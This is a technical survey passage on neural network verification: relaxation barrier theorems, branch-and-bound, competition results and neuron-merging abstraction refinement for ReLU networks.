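Mirman and colleagues proved a limit that applies to ReLU networks of every size. Their dataset has three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2. The network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can require the sign to stay correct for every change to the input smaller than 1.

The network 1 − |x| meets this requirement. Written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it has interval bounds of [1 − 2ε, 1] when x ranges over [−ε, ε], so interval analysis can prove that the middle point is robust only for ε below 0.5. Interval analysis succeeds at larger ε on some other networks, but Mirman and colleagues proved that it fails at some ε below 1 for every network that meets the requirement.

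The output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is 0 at both. The network maps both inputs to the same number, so their values must merge at some step, either in an addition or on the flat part of a ReLU. Suppose they merge in an addition, where one input gives 3 + 1 and the other gives 1 + 3. The midpoint (2, 2) also sums to 4, and it lies strictly inside the box spanned by (3, 1) and (1, 3). Interval analysis still covers this midpoint if we shrink the input range slightly. So there is a range [a, b], with a and b strictly between −1 and 1, whose interval output contains 0. The robustness proof then fails at every ε large enough for [−ε, ε] to contain [a, b].

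This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which lets us choose the network after fixing ε. Some network works for each ε below 1, even though no single network works for all of them. For example, at ε = 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle range, so a network whose interval bounds are accurate to within 0.005 is enough. At ε = 0.999, the function can be as low as 0.001, so we need a more accurate network.

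With one hidden layer, intervals can fail even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart on a line and alternate their classes. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on 2/α + 5 (rounded up) or more such points, which is nine points at a radius of 0.5. Positive and negative contributions from neurons can cancel in the network's true slope, but the interval's width depends on the sum of their absolute values. A neuron that switches on along the line stays on at every later point, so this sum grows towards at least one end until the interval is too wide. Deeper networks do not have this limit at any fixed radius below 1, by the approximation theorem.

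Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results support this explanation only weakly, since neither theorem applies directly to CIFAR-10 benchmarks, because these fix the radius in advance and use deep networks.

### Which functions each relaxation can handle

Baader and colleagues asked which functions can be expressed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every input box. All the functions considered are continuous and piecewise linear, like those that ReLU networks compute. The table gives the answers as of 2023.

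| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed slope | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interval analysis can be exact for monotone functions because they can be built from clipped steps using nested ReLUs, like those in the formula above. The triangle relaxation can be exact for convex functions of one input because such a function can be written as a linear function plus a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, and adding the hulls of these terms gives the hull of the sum. A relaxation of a whole layer is exact for every network with one hidden layer because the output is a linear function of that layer.

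The failure on the maximum is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives the exact bounds. The obvious network for computing it is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2. This bounds the network's output by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

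Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum of x and y and always have exact triangle bounds. Such a network divides the plane into finitely many regions, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood where every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that neighbourhood, they can replace the network with one that has a single ReLU, without loosening the triangle bounds. To compute the maximum, this smaller network must be y + ReLU(x − y), which the triangle does not bound exactly.

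The triangle loses precision here because it relates the ReLU's output c only to the difference x − y. On the unit square, c also satisfies c ≤ 1 − y, because neither x nor y exceeds 1. This gives the exact bound y + c ≤ 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses constraints of this kind, which relate a ReLU's output to the individual values that feed into it. Its fast verifier outperforms the best possible method based on triangles. So the single-neuron barrier applies only to relaxations that treat a neuron's input as a single number.

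### A barrier for all convex relaxations

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that relaxing many neurons together is not always exact, and formalised all their proofs in Lean. They start with the best possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the convex hull of the joint inputs and outputs of each whole layer.

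Their example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

and then u₁ = ReLU(z₁) and u₂ = ReLU(z₂). The remaining layers use four more ReLUs to compute

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The sum z₁ + z₂ = −2x₁ − 1 is at most 1, so if both terms are positive, (u₁, u₂) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only z₁ is positive, u₂ is 0 and u₁ can be as large as 2, and the same holds with the indices swapped. The reachable set is thus the triangle plus two line segments, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the other from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

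On the triangle, y = 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each spike, one of the absolute values is 1, so y is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The tips of the spikes, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are the activations for the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The point (1, 1) is halfway between them, and y would be 0 there. No input produces (1, 1), but every convex set that contains both tips also contains it. Later layers cannot exclude it, because their constraints must allow every point in the set they receive. The layerwise relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the error arbitrarily large, and a related construction makes it large even relative to the true output range.

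A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers together. If it covers all L layers of the network, its bounds are exact, but computing them is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues proved that covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% does not guarantee exact bounds. They insert layers that pass their values on unchanged between the part of the network that produces u and the part that computes y. For example, if each part has three layers, inserting 64 layers gives a network of 70. A relaxation that covers 90% of the layers at a time then covers 63, so it can never include layers from both parts. The set of values it allows for u when it reaches the second part is again convex and contains (1, 1).

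Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. For any such relaxation, any input set with flat sides and any error threshold, there is a ReLU network on which the error exceeds the threshold. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

### Restoring exactness

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the best layerwise relaxation exact. One is to add neurons that clip the output. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y on the input set, the added layer computes

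m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

The added layer leaves every reachable output unchanged. For every y, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. These constraints are linear, so they also hold on the convex hull, and the final bounds are exactly m and n. The method is not practical because it requires knowing the exact bounds before adding the layer.

Clipping makes the bounds exact on one input set chosen in advance. Even intervals can achieve this if we nest the clipping ReLUs, because n − ReLU(n − y) is at most n whatever the bounds on y are, and another ReLU enforces the lower limit in the same way. Mao and colleagues regard single-neuron relaxations as unable to achieve it because of the failure on the maximum, but that failure concerns exactness on every box.

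The other way is to divide the input set into convex pieces. If the set of activations for a piece is still convex after every layer, the relaxation is exact on that piece, and the smallest and largest bounds over all the pieces are exact for the whole input set. In the example, three pieces are enough:

- where z₁ and z₂ are both at most 1, the activations (u₁, u₂) fill the triangle
- where z₁ ≥ 1, they fill the spike from (1, 0) to (2, 0)
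- where z₂ ≥ 1, they fill the spike from (0, 1) to (0, 2)

No later ReLU changes sign within a piece, so every set stays convex and the lower bound is 1 on each piece. If we instead split until every ReLU in the network is stable, we need at least six pieces.

Mao and colleagues proved that the layerwise relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron method that splits until every ReLU is stable. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, the layerwise relaxation needs one piece, while the single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1), or 524,288 for 20 inputs. Relaxing a whole layer jointly can take exponentially many constraints, so fewer pieces do not always mean less computation, but for the maximum the number of constraints grows only linearly with d.

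### Inexact bounds can still prove a specification

The theorems do not rule out proving a specification that has enough slack. In the spike example, the inexact lower bound of 0 still proves that y is above −0.5.

The barrier theorems are also weak evidence about typical trained networks, because each one fixes the relaxation first and then constructs a network on which it fails. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with intervals, inexact bounds prevented almost no robustness proofs. On the networks that Salman and colleagues tested, the inexactness matters much more. If the best triangle bounds can certify robustness only up to a third of the size of the smallest harmful change to an image, then between that radius and the full size, the specification is true but has too little slack for the relaxation to prove it. The verifier then has to use a tighter relaxation or split the problem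 into cases.

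## Regaining a definite answer by splitting cases

An abstraction usually loses less precision on a smaller set of inputs. So when a quickly computed bound fails to settle whether a specification holds, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This method is called branch-and-bound, and the best-performing verifiers all rely on it.

### The branch-and-bound loop

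Take the absolute-value network again, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], and the specification that y is at most 1.5. A verifier that uses intervals proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds the output on the whole input set. The result is [0, 2], which does not prove the specification.
2. It runs the real network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample. It finds none, because y never exceeds 1.
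3. It splits the input set into [−1, 0] and [0, 1].
4. It bounds the output on each part. On [0, 1], −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and y again lies in [0, 1].

Both bounds are now exact, and both prove the specification. If either part were still undecided, the verifier would split it again. It stops when it has proved every part or found a real counterexample.

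Each bound is sound on its own part, and the parts together cover the input set, so the largest of their upper bounds is a valid upper bound for the whole set. A verifier that runs out of time therefore still has a valid bound, though it is too loose to settle the question. Splitting in a poor place wastes time but can't produce a false proof, so verifiers can use rules of thumb to choose where to split.

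### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

Splitting the input set works well for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs, so halving each input range once gives 32 parts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² parts.

For images, verifiers usually split on unstable ReLUs instead. In one case the ReLU is on (its input is at least 0), and in the other it is off (its input is at most 0). Every input to the network belongs to at least one of the two cases.

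The earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], has a true maximum of 2, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, so it can't prove that y is at most 2.5. If the first ReLU is off, y is just ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2. If it is on, the relaxation still gives 3, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU as well. With both on, y = 2x₁, and with only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so the proof needs three cases instead of four.

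Once every unstable ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and so are the inequalities that define the case. A linear program then finds the exact worst output and an input that produces it. If that output is acceptable, the case is proved; otherwise, the input is a real counterexample. There are finitely many cases, so the verifier is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer.

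Splitting only the inputs does not guarantee a definite answer. For the earlier network x + (−x), interval arithmetic bounds the output by [−w, w] on a part of width w. Parts of width 0.01 are therefore enough to prove that the output is at most 0.01, but no finite number of parts proves that it is at most 0.

### The worst case and ordinary cases

The number of cases in branch-and-bound can double with each unstable ReLU, and the problem is hard for other complete methods too. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some networks.

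We can see why by turning 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. A few more ReLUs compute min(a, 1 − a) for each variable, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these values 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

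The theorem concerns the hardest possible networks, so it doesn't establish how hard a typical trained network is to verify. Not every encoded puzzle is hard either. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Early attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 specifications in the standard set, taking at most two minutes for each.

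However, a complete verifier may still take too long to give an answer. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). A year later, it ran out of time on 11 of the 100 encoded puzzles.

### Using the conditions that define a case

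Fixing a ReLU as on or off removes its relaxation error, but a verifier gets much tighter bounds if it also uses the condition that defines the case. In the absolute-value network, if ReLU(x) is on and ReLU(−x) is off, then y = x. A verifier that still bounds x over the full input range [−1, 1] gets a lower bound of −1, but the case contains only inputs with x ≥ 0, so the true minimum is 0.

Linear bound propagation can include the condition by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βx can only lower the value, so y ≥ x − βx. With β = 1, the right side is 0 for every x, and the bound is exact. In general, if every input in the case satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0, then

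a·x + c ≥ a·x + c + β(g·x + h).

The verifier uses a short formula to minimise the right side over the whole input box. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so α,β-CROWN can tune these multipliers and the ReLU slopes α together by gradient steps. It handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

Cutting planes tighten the relaxation itself. In the network with two ReLUs, the triangle relaxation allows both to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The constraint that their sum is at most 2 is a cutting plane, because it removes this false behaviour and keeps every real one. The verifier can add such constraints with multipliers too.

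A verifier can derive some cutting planes from its own search. If it has proved that no violation occurs with neuron A on and neuron B off, it can exclude that combination from every later case without missing a counterexample. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, derives constraints this way. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a benchmark of 30 image-classification specifications, of which at most 29 are true. It lists 20 proofs without cutting planes and 25 with BICCOS.

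### Clipping away inputs that no longer matter

Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN computed the ranges of the hidden neurons once and reused them in every case. Recomputing them for each case would take too long, but the original ranges are often needlessly wide. In the absolute-value network, if ReLU(x) is on, then −x can't be positive. A verifier that keeps the original range of −x still treats ReLU(−x) as unstable and may split on it.

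Clip-and-Verify uses the condition x ≥ 0 to cut the input range to [0, 1] and inserts this smaller range into its stored linear bounds. ReLU(−x) is then stable and needs no split. For a network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues found that updating the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per case, while full recomputation could take 10 seconds.

The method has two versions, which differ in how much of the condition they keep. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Relaxed clipping uses the condition to shrink the box. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂, so both range over [−1, 0]. On this box, x₁ + x₂ can still be as high as 0. Complete clipping applies the condition directly when bounding each quantity, so it gives the exact maximum of x₁ + x₂, which is −1.

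With one condition, complete clipping finds the best value of a single multiplier exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This was about 880 times faster than a commercial linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations, and similarly accurate.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits inputs. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≥ 0 on [−1, 1], and the verifier has found the linear lower bound f(x) ≥ x + 0.5. This bound proves the specification for every x ≥ −0.5 in the range. Earlier versions didn't use this partial result and split the whole range, but Clip-and-Verify keeps only [−1, −0.5] for further work.

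On a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million (96%). On ACAS Xu, it reduced them by 79%. But on a set of networks for databases and video streaming, complete clipping took 2,846 seconds while relaxed clipping took 1,166, even though complete clipping needed fewer cases.

The extra work is worthwhile on the hardest problems. On a larger drone-control task, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after more than a billion cases. The gains on large image classifiers are smaller. Of 200 specifications for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, BICCOS proved 121 without clipping and 131 with it, and at most 168 could be true.

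### What verifiers solve in competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. Participants propose benchmarks, each a set of networks and specifications with time limits, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportional share, so every benchmark has the same weight. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it.

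α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025 with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3) followed. In July 2026, with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6. PyRAT had 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5.

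α,β-CROWN correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 specifications in the 2026 main track, or 94%. Almost a third of the total came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, which it solved completely, so the overall percentage hides large differences. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
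| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark give an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true specifications. α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, proved all 139.

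The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations other than ReLU. The vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude the specifications that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, so success rates on ordinary images would be higher.

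Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer specifications. This result needs confirmation because the benchmark contains almost no specifications with known counterexamples, so it might not expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. No tool proved any specification for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are rounded to −1 or 1.

A complete verifier can also run out of time on networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 specifications. One of the networks reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255, slightly above AD-CERT's 65.08%. A wider version had better standard accuracy but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with another 14.33% of images undecided. Its true robustness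 could be as high as 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the narrower network.

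## Merging neurons into a smaller network and refining it

The verifiers described so far keep every neuron and simplify the sets of values that pass through them. A verifier can also simplify the network itself by merging neurons. If it merges them so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's, any upper limit on the smaller network's output also holds for the original.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) does this for ReLU networks with a single output y and specifications of the form "y is at most c". We can put many other specifications into this form by adding a few neurons. For example, to check that neither class 1 nor class 2 ever scores higher than class 0, we can define y = ReLU(o₁ − o₀) + ReLU(o₂ − o₀) and require y to be at most 0.

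### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

To keep the smaller network's output above the original's, the verifier must determine whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output y. Many neurons do both, raising y along one path through the network and lowering it along another. The method therefore starts by splitting each hidden neuron into copies that each have only one of these effects.

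The method works backwards from the output y. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers y, and decreasing if raising its value never raises y. After classifying the neurons in one layer, the method makes up to four copies of each neuron in the layer before. Every copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it has the same value as the original neuron. The method divides the original's outgoing weights among the copies as follows.

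| Outgoing weights | Neurons they lead to | Class of the copy | Incoming weights after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Increasing | Increasing | Maximum |
| Negative | Decreasing | Increasing | Maximum |
| Positive | Decreasing | Decreasing | Minimum |
| Negative | Increasing | Decreasing | Minimum |

For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 to two increasing neurons and weight 4 to a decreasing neuron needs three copies, one for each weight. Each outgoing weight belongs to exactly one copy, so the new network computes the same function as the old one, but it can have four times as many hidden neurons.

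### Merging two neurons

The method can now merge any two neurons in the same layer and the same row of the table. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, it takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are increasing and the smaller if they are decreasing.

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and b = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- y = 2a + b

Both neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights. The merged neuron's incoming weights are max(1, 2) = 2 and max(3, 1) = 3, and its outgoing weight is 2 + 1 = 3, so the smaller network computes

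y′ = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂).

The maximum of y is 11 and the maximum of y′ is 15, both at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The smaller network is therefore enough to prove that y is at most 16, but not that y is at most 12.

Merging any two neurons of this class never makes y′ lower than y. Suppose the two neurons receive the values v₁, v₂, … from the previous layer, with weights p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …. If no vᵢ is negative, then max(pᵢ, qᵢ)·vᵢ is at least as large as both pᵢvᵢ and qᵢvᵢ. Summing over i and applying ReLU, which never decreases, shows that the merged neuron's value m is at least as large as the original neurons' values a and b. A neuron in the next layer that used to receive sa + tb, with s and t positive, now receives (s + t)m, which is at least as much. Neurons of this class lead only to increasing neurons, so the output cannot fall.

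The other three classes have similar proofs. The merged neuron belongs to the same class as the two it replaces, so the argument also covers later merges. If merging continues until no two neurons in a layer share a class, each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

The proof requires the values coming from the previous layer to be non-negative. In the example, if x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the original output would be 4 and the merged output only 3. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the condition always holds after the first hidden layer. For the first hidden layer, the network's inputs must be non-negative. If an input x can go down to some negative number l, we can use x − l as the input instead and move the constant into the biases, which merge by the same maximum or minimum rule.

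### Refining after a spurious counterexample

When the smaller network violates a specification, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues published in 2000 for model checking, the automatic checking of hardware and software designs. For neural networks, it works as follows:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
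2. Use an ordinary verifier to check whether the small network's output can exceed c. If it can't, the specification holds for the original network.
3. If it can, the verifier returns an input on which this happens. Run the original network on that input. If its output also exceeds c, the counterexample is real.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Split a merged neuron and return to step 2.

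For the specification that y is at most 12, the verifier might return the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y′ is 15. The original network outputs 11 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores a and b, and the verifier then proves the specification on the original network.

In a larger network, one split restores only a small part of the original. The output after a split lies between the original output and the previous merged output, because merging the same neurons again would produce the previous network. The refinement loop always ends if the underlying verifier is complete, since enough splits recover the original network.

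The method uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) have been merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. For each incoming connection, the method multiplies the change in weight by the change in the neuron's value. The largest product is 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 4 for the third, so the method splits off the first neuron.

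### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. Splitting the neurons into classes before merging raises this number to as many as 1,200. They ran Marabou, a complete verifier that splits ReLUs into cases, with and without merging, and allowed 20 hours per problem.

The first experiment checked two properties on each network, making 90 problems. Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On the problems that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks used to settle these problems averaged 385 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, while the originals had 310. Merging therefore made verification faster without making the networks smaller. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original neurons were still merged.

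The second experiment had 900 robustness problems, 20 for each network. Marabou solved 893 of them alone but only 805 with merging. On those 805, merging cut the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks had an average of 104.4 neurons. At the input points used, the best advisory was well ahead of the runner-up, and this wide margin suits a coarse abstraction.

Merging as much as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping once the small network violated the specification on a sampled input, although Elboher and colleagues had expected the opposite. The coarsest networks needed more refinements, but Marabou checked each network quickly.

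Three current verifiers settle every standard ACAS Xu specification within two minutes, so a large speed-up over Marabou in 2019 is only weak evidence that merging would help today's tools.

### Reusing proofs and raising the limit

After each refinement, the basic method checks the new network from scratch. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) reuse cases the verifier has already ruled out. Suppose it has proved that no violation occurs while a merged increasing neuron is on. After splitting that neuron into a and b, it can skip the cases in which both a and b are on. If both are on, the merged neuron would be on too, because its input is at least as large as theirs. The merged network's output is also at least as large as the refined network's, so any violation in the refined network would also be a violation in the merged network, in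 a case already ruled out.

This shortcut is valid only if the verifier has fixed the other neurons in the same layer and in earlier layers the same way in both searches. It must also have fixed every increasing neuron in later layers as on and every decreasing one as off. On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems with a two-hour limit, residual reasoning reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5%. The bookkeeping took almost 10% of the running time.

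In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) keep the merged network but raise the limit it has to meet. If the merged output always exceeds the original by at least d, then proving that the merged output is at most c + d also proves that the original is at most c. Their example is y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), with x in [20, 21] and a limit of 800. The merged network computes 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470 and so exceeds the limit. But interval bounds show that y is at most 714, so the merged output exceeds y by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. The new limit is 800 + 686 = 1,486, which the merged network meets.

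However, the bound of 714 already proves that y is at most 800, without any merged network. Whenever this method raises the limit and obtains a proof, the bound on the original output is also enough by itself. Let u be that upper bound and l the lower bound on the merged output, so that d = l − u. The merged output is always at least l, so it can stay below the raised limit c + l − u only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c.

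In tests on ACAS Xu and three small MNIST networks, raising the limit increased the number of finished problems from 1,618 to 2,674. Cohen and colleagues credit the higher limit, but they didn't compare it with simply bounding the original network first, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

### Merge and freeze

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) changes the method more, splitting each neuron into at most two copies instead of four. Two are enough because the proof only requires merged neurons to move the output in the same direction. The earlier neuron with outgoing weights 2, −1 and 4 needs only two copies, since the copies with weights −1 and 4 are both decreasing, so one copy can carry both.

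They also add an operation called freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron is increasing and its lower bound if the neuron is decreasing, so the output again cannot fall. The constant then becomes part of the next layer's biases, and the neuron is removed.

In the running example, a is at most 4. Freezing it gives

y″ = 8 + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂),

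whose maximum is 11. This proves that y is at most 12, which merging a and b could not do. Freezing is exact here because a and b reach their maxima at the same input. Elsewhere it can be worse than merging. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, for instance, the original and merged outputs are both 0, but the frozen output is 8. The method estimates the loss of precision from each operation and chooses the smaller one.

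Refinement can undo both operations, but the order matters when merges affect neighbouring layers. Suppose two increasing neurons in one layer feed two increasing neurons in the next, the first with weights 1 and 0 and the second with weights 0 and 1. If we merge the first layer first, its weights add up to 1 and 1, and merging the second layer then takes their maximum, which is 1. If we merge the second layer first, the maxima are 1 and 1, and merging the first layer then adds them to give 2. Undoing merges in an arbitrary order can therefore produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. Liu and colleagues record which steps depend on which, and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

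They tested the method with Marabou and with Planet, another complete verifier, allowing ten hours for each robustness problem.

| Network | Verifier | Solved alone | Solved with merge and freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | Marabou | 69 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | Planet | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 600 hidden neurons | Marabou | 16 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
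| CIFAR-10, 600 hidden neurons | Planet | 1 of 48 | 21 of 48 |

The extra steps raised Marabou's average time on the easiest MNIST problems from 60 to 100 seconds, but they helped on harder problems.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method, merge and freeze, with the original one on 900 ACAS Xu robustness problems, with a one-hour limit. For input changes of up to 0.01, both methods solved about 890 problems, but merge and freeze took an average of 50 seconds per problem, while the original method took at least 629. At 0.04, merge and freeze solved 886 problems, while the original method solved 327 with the cautious start and 233 with maximal merging. On the problems it solved at 0.04, the original method's final networks had an average of 684 to 884 hidden neurons, far more than the 104 that Elboher and colleagues reported for their own robustness problems. How much merging shrinks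 a network therefore seems to depend heavily on the problem.

### Merging without a direction

Other methods can merge neurons without determining whether they raise or lower the output. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) uses intervals as the merged network's weights. When n neurons merge, each outgoing weight becomes an interval from n times the smallest original weight to n times the largest. The factor n is necessary because one neuron replaces n. If two neurons each output 1 and feed the next neuron with weight 1, they contribute 2 in total, but a merged neuron with output 1 and weight 1 would contribute only 1.

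In the running example, the merged neuron has incoming weights in [1, 2] and [1, 3] and an outgoing weight in [2, 4]. This gives an upper bound of 4 × 5 = 20, which is looser than the directional method's 15, but one interval network provides both upper and lower bounds.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested random groupings of neurons on ACAS Xu. The commercial optimiser they used never finished on the full network but finished on the merged ones. With only two merged neurons per layer, the upper bound varied by a factor of two between groupings, so the choice of neurons to merge matters a great deal.

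*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi et al., 2020) runs the network on sample inputs, clusters neurons with similar activations, and keeps one neuron from each cluster. That neuron takes over the outgoing weights of the others. To transfer a proof to the original network, the method widens the bounds by the differences between neurons measured on the samples.

These differences may not hold for other inputs. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both 0 at the sample x = 0 but differ everywhere else. The transferred proof is sound only if the measured differences hold for the whole input set. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) notes more generally that merging based on weights can give guarantees for every input, while merging based on sampled activations relies on later inputs being similar to the samples.

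Even with these error terms, little merging was possible. On an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After Ashok and colleagues removed 14.7% of the neurons, they could transfer proofs for 195 images to the original network, and the whole process took 36 minutes. When they removed 19.4%, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but none of those proofs transferred because the error terms had become too large.

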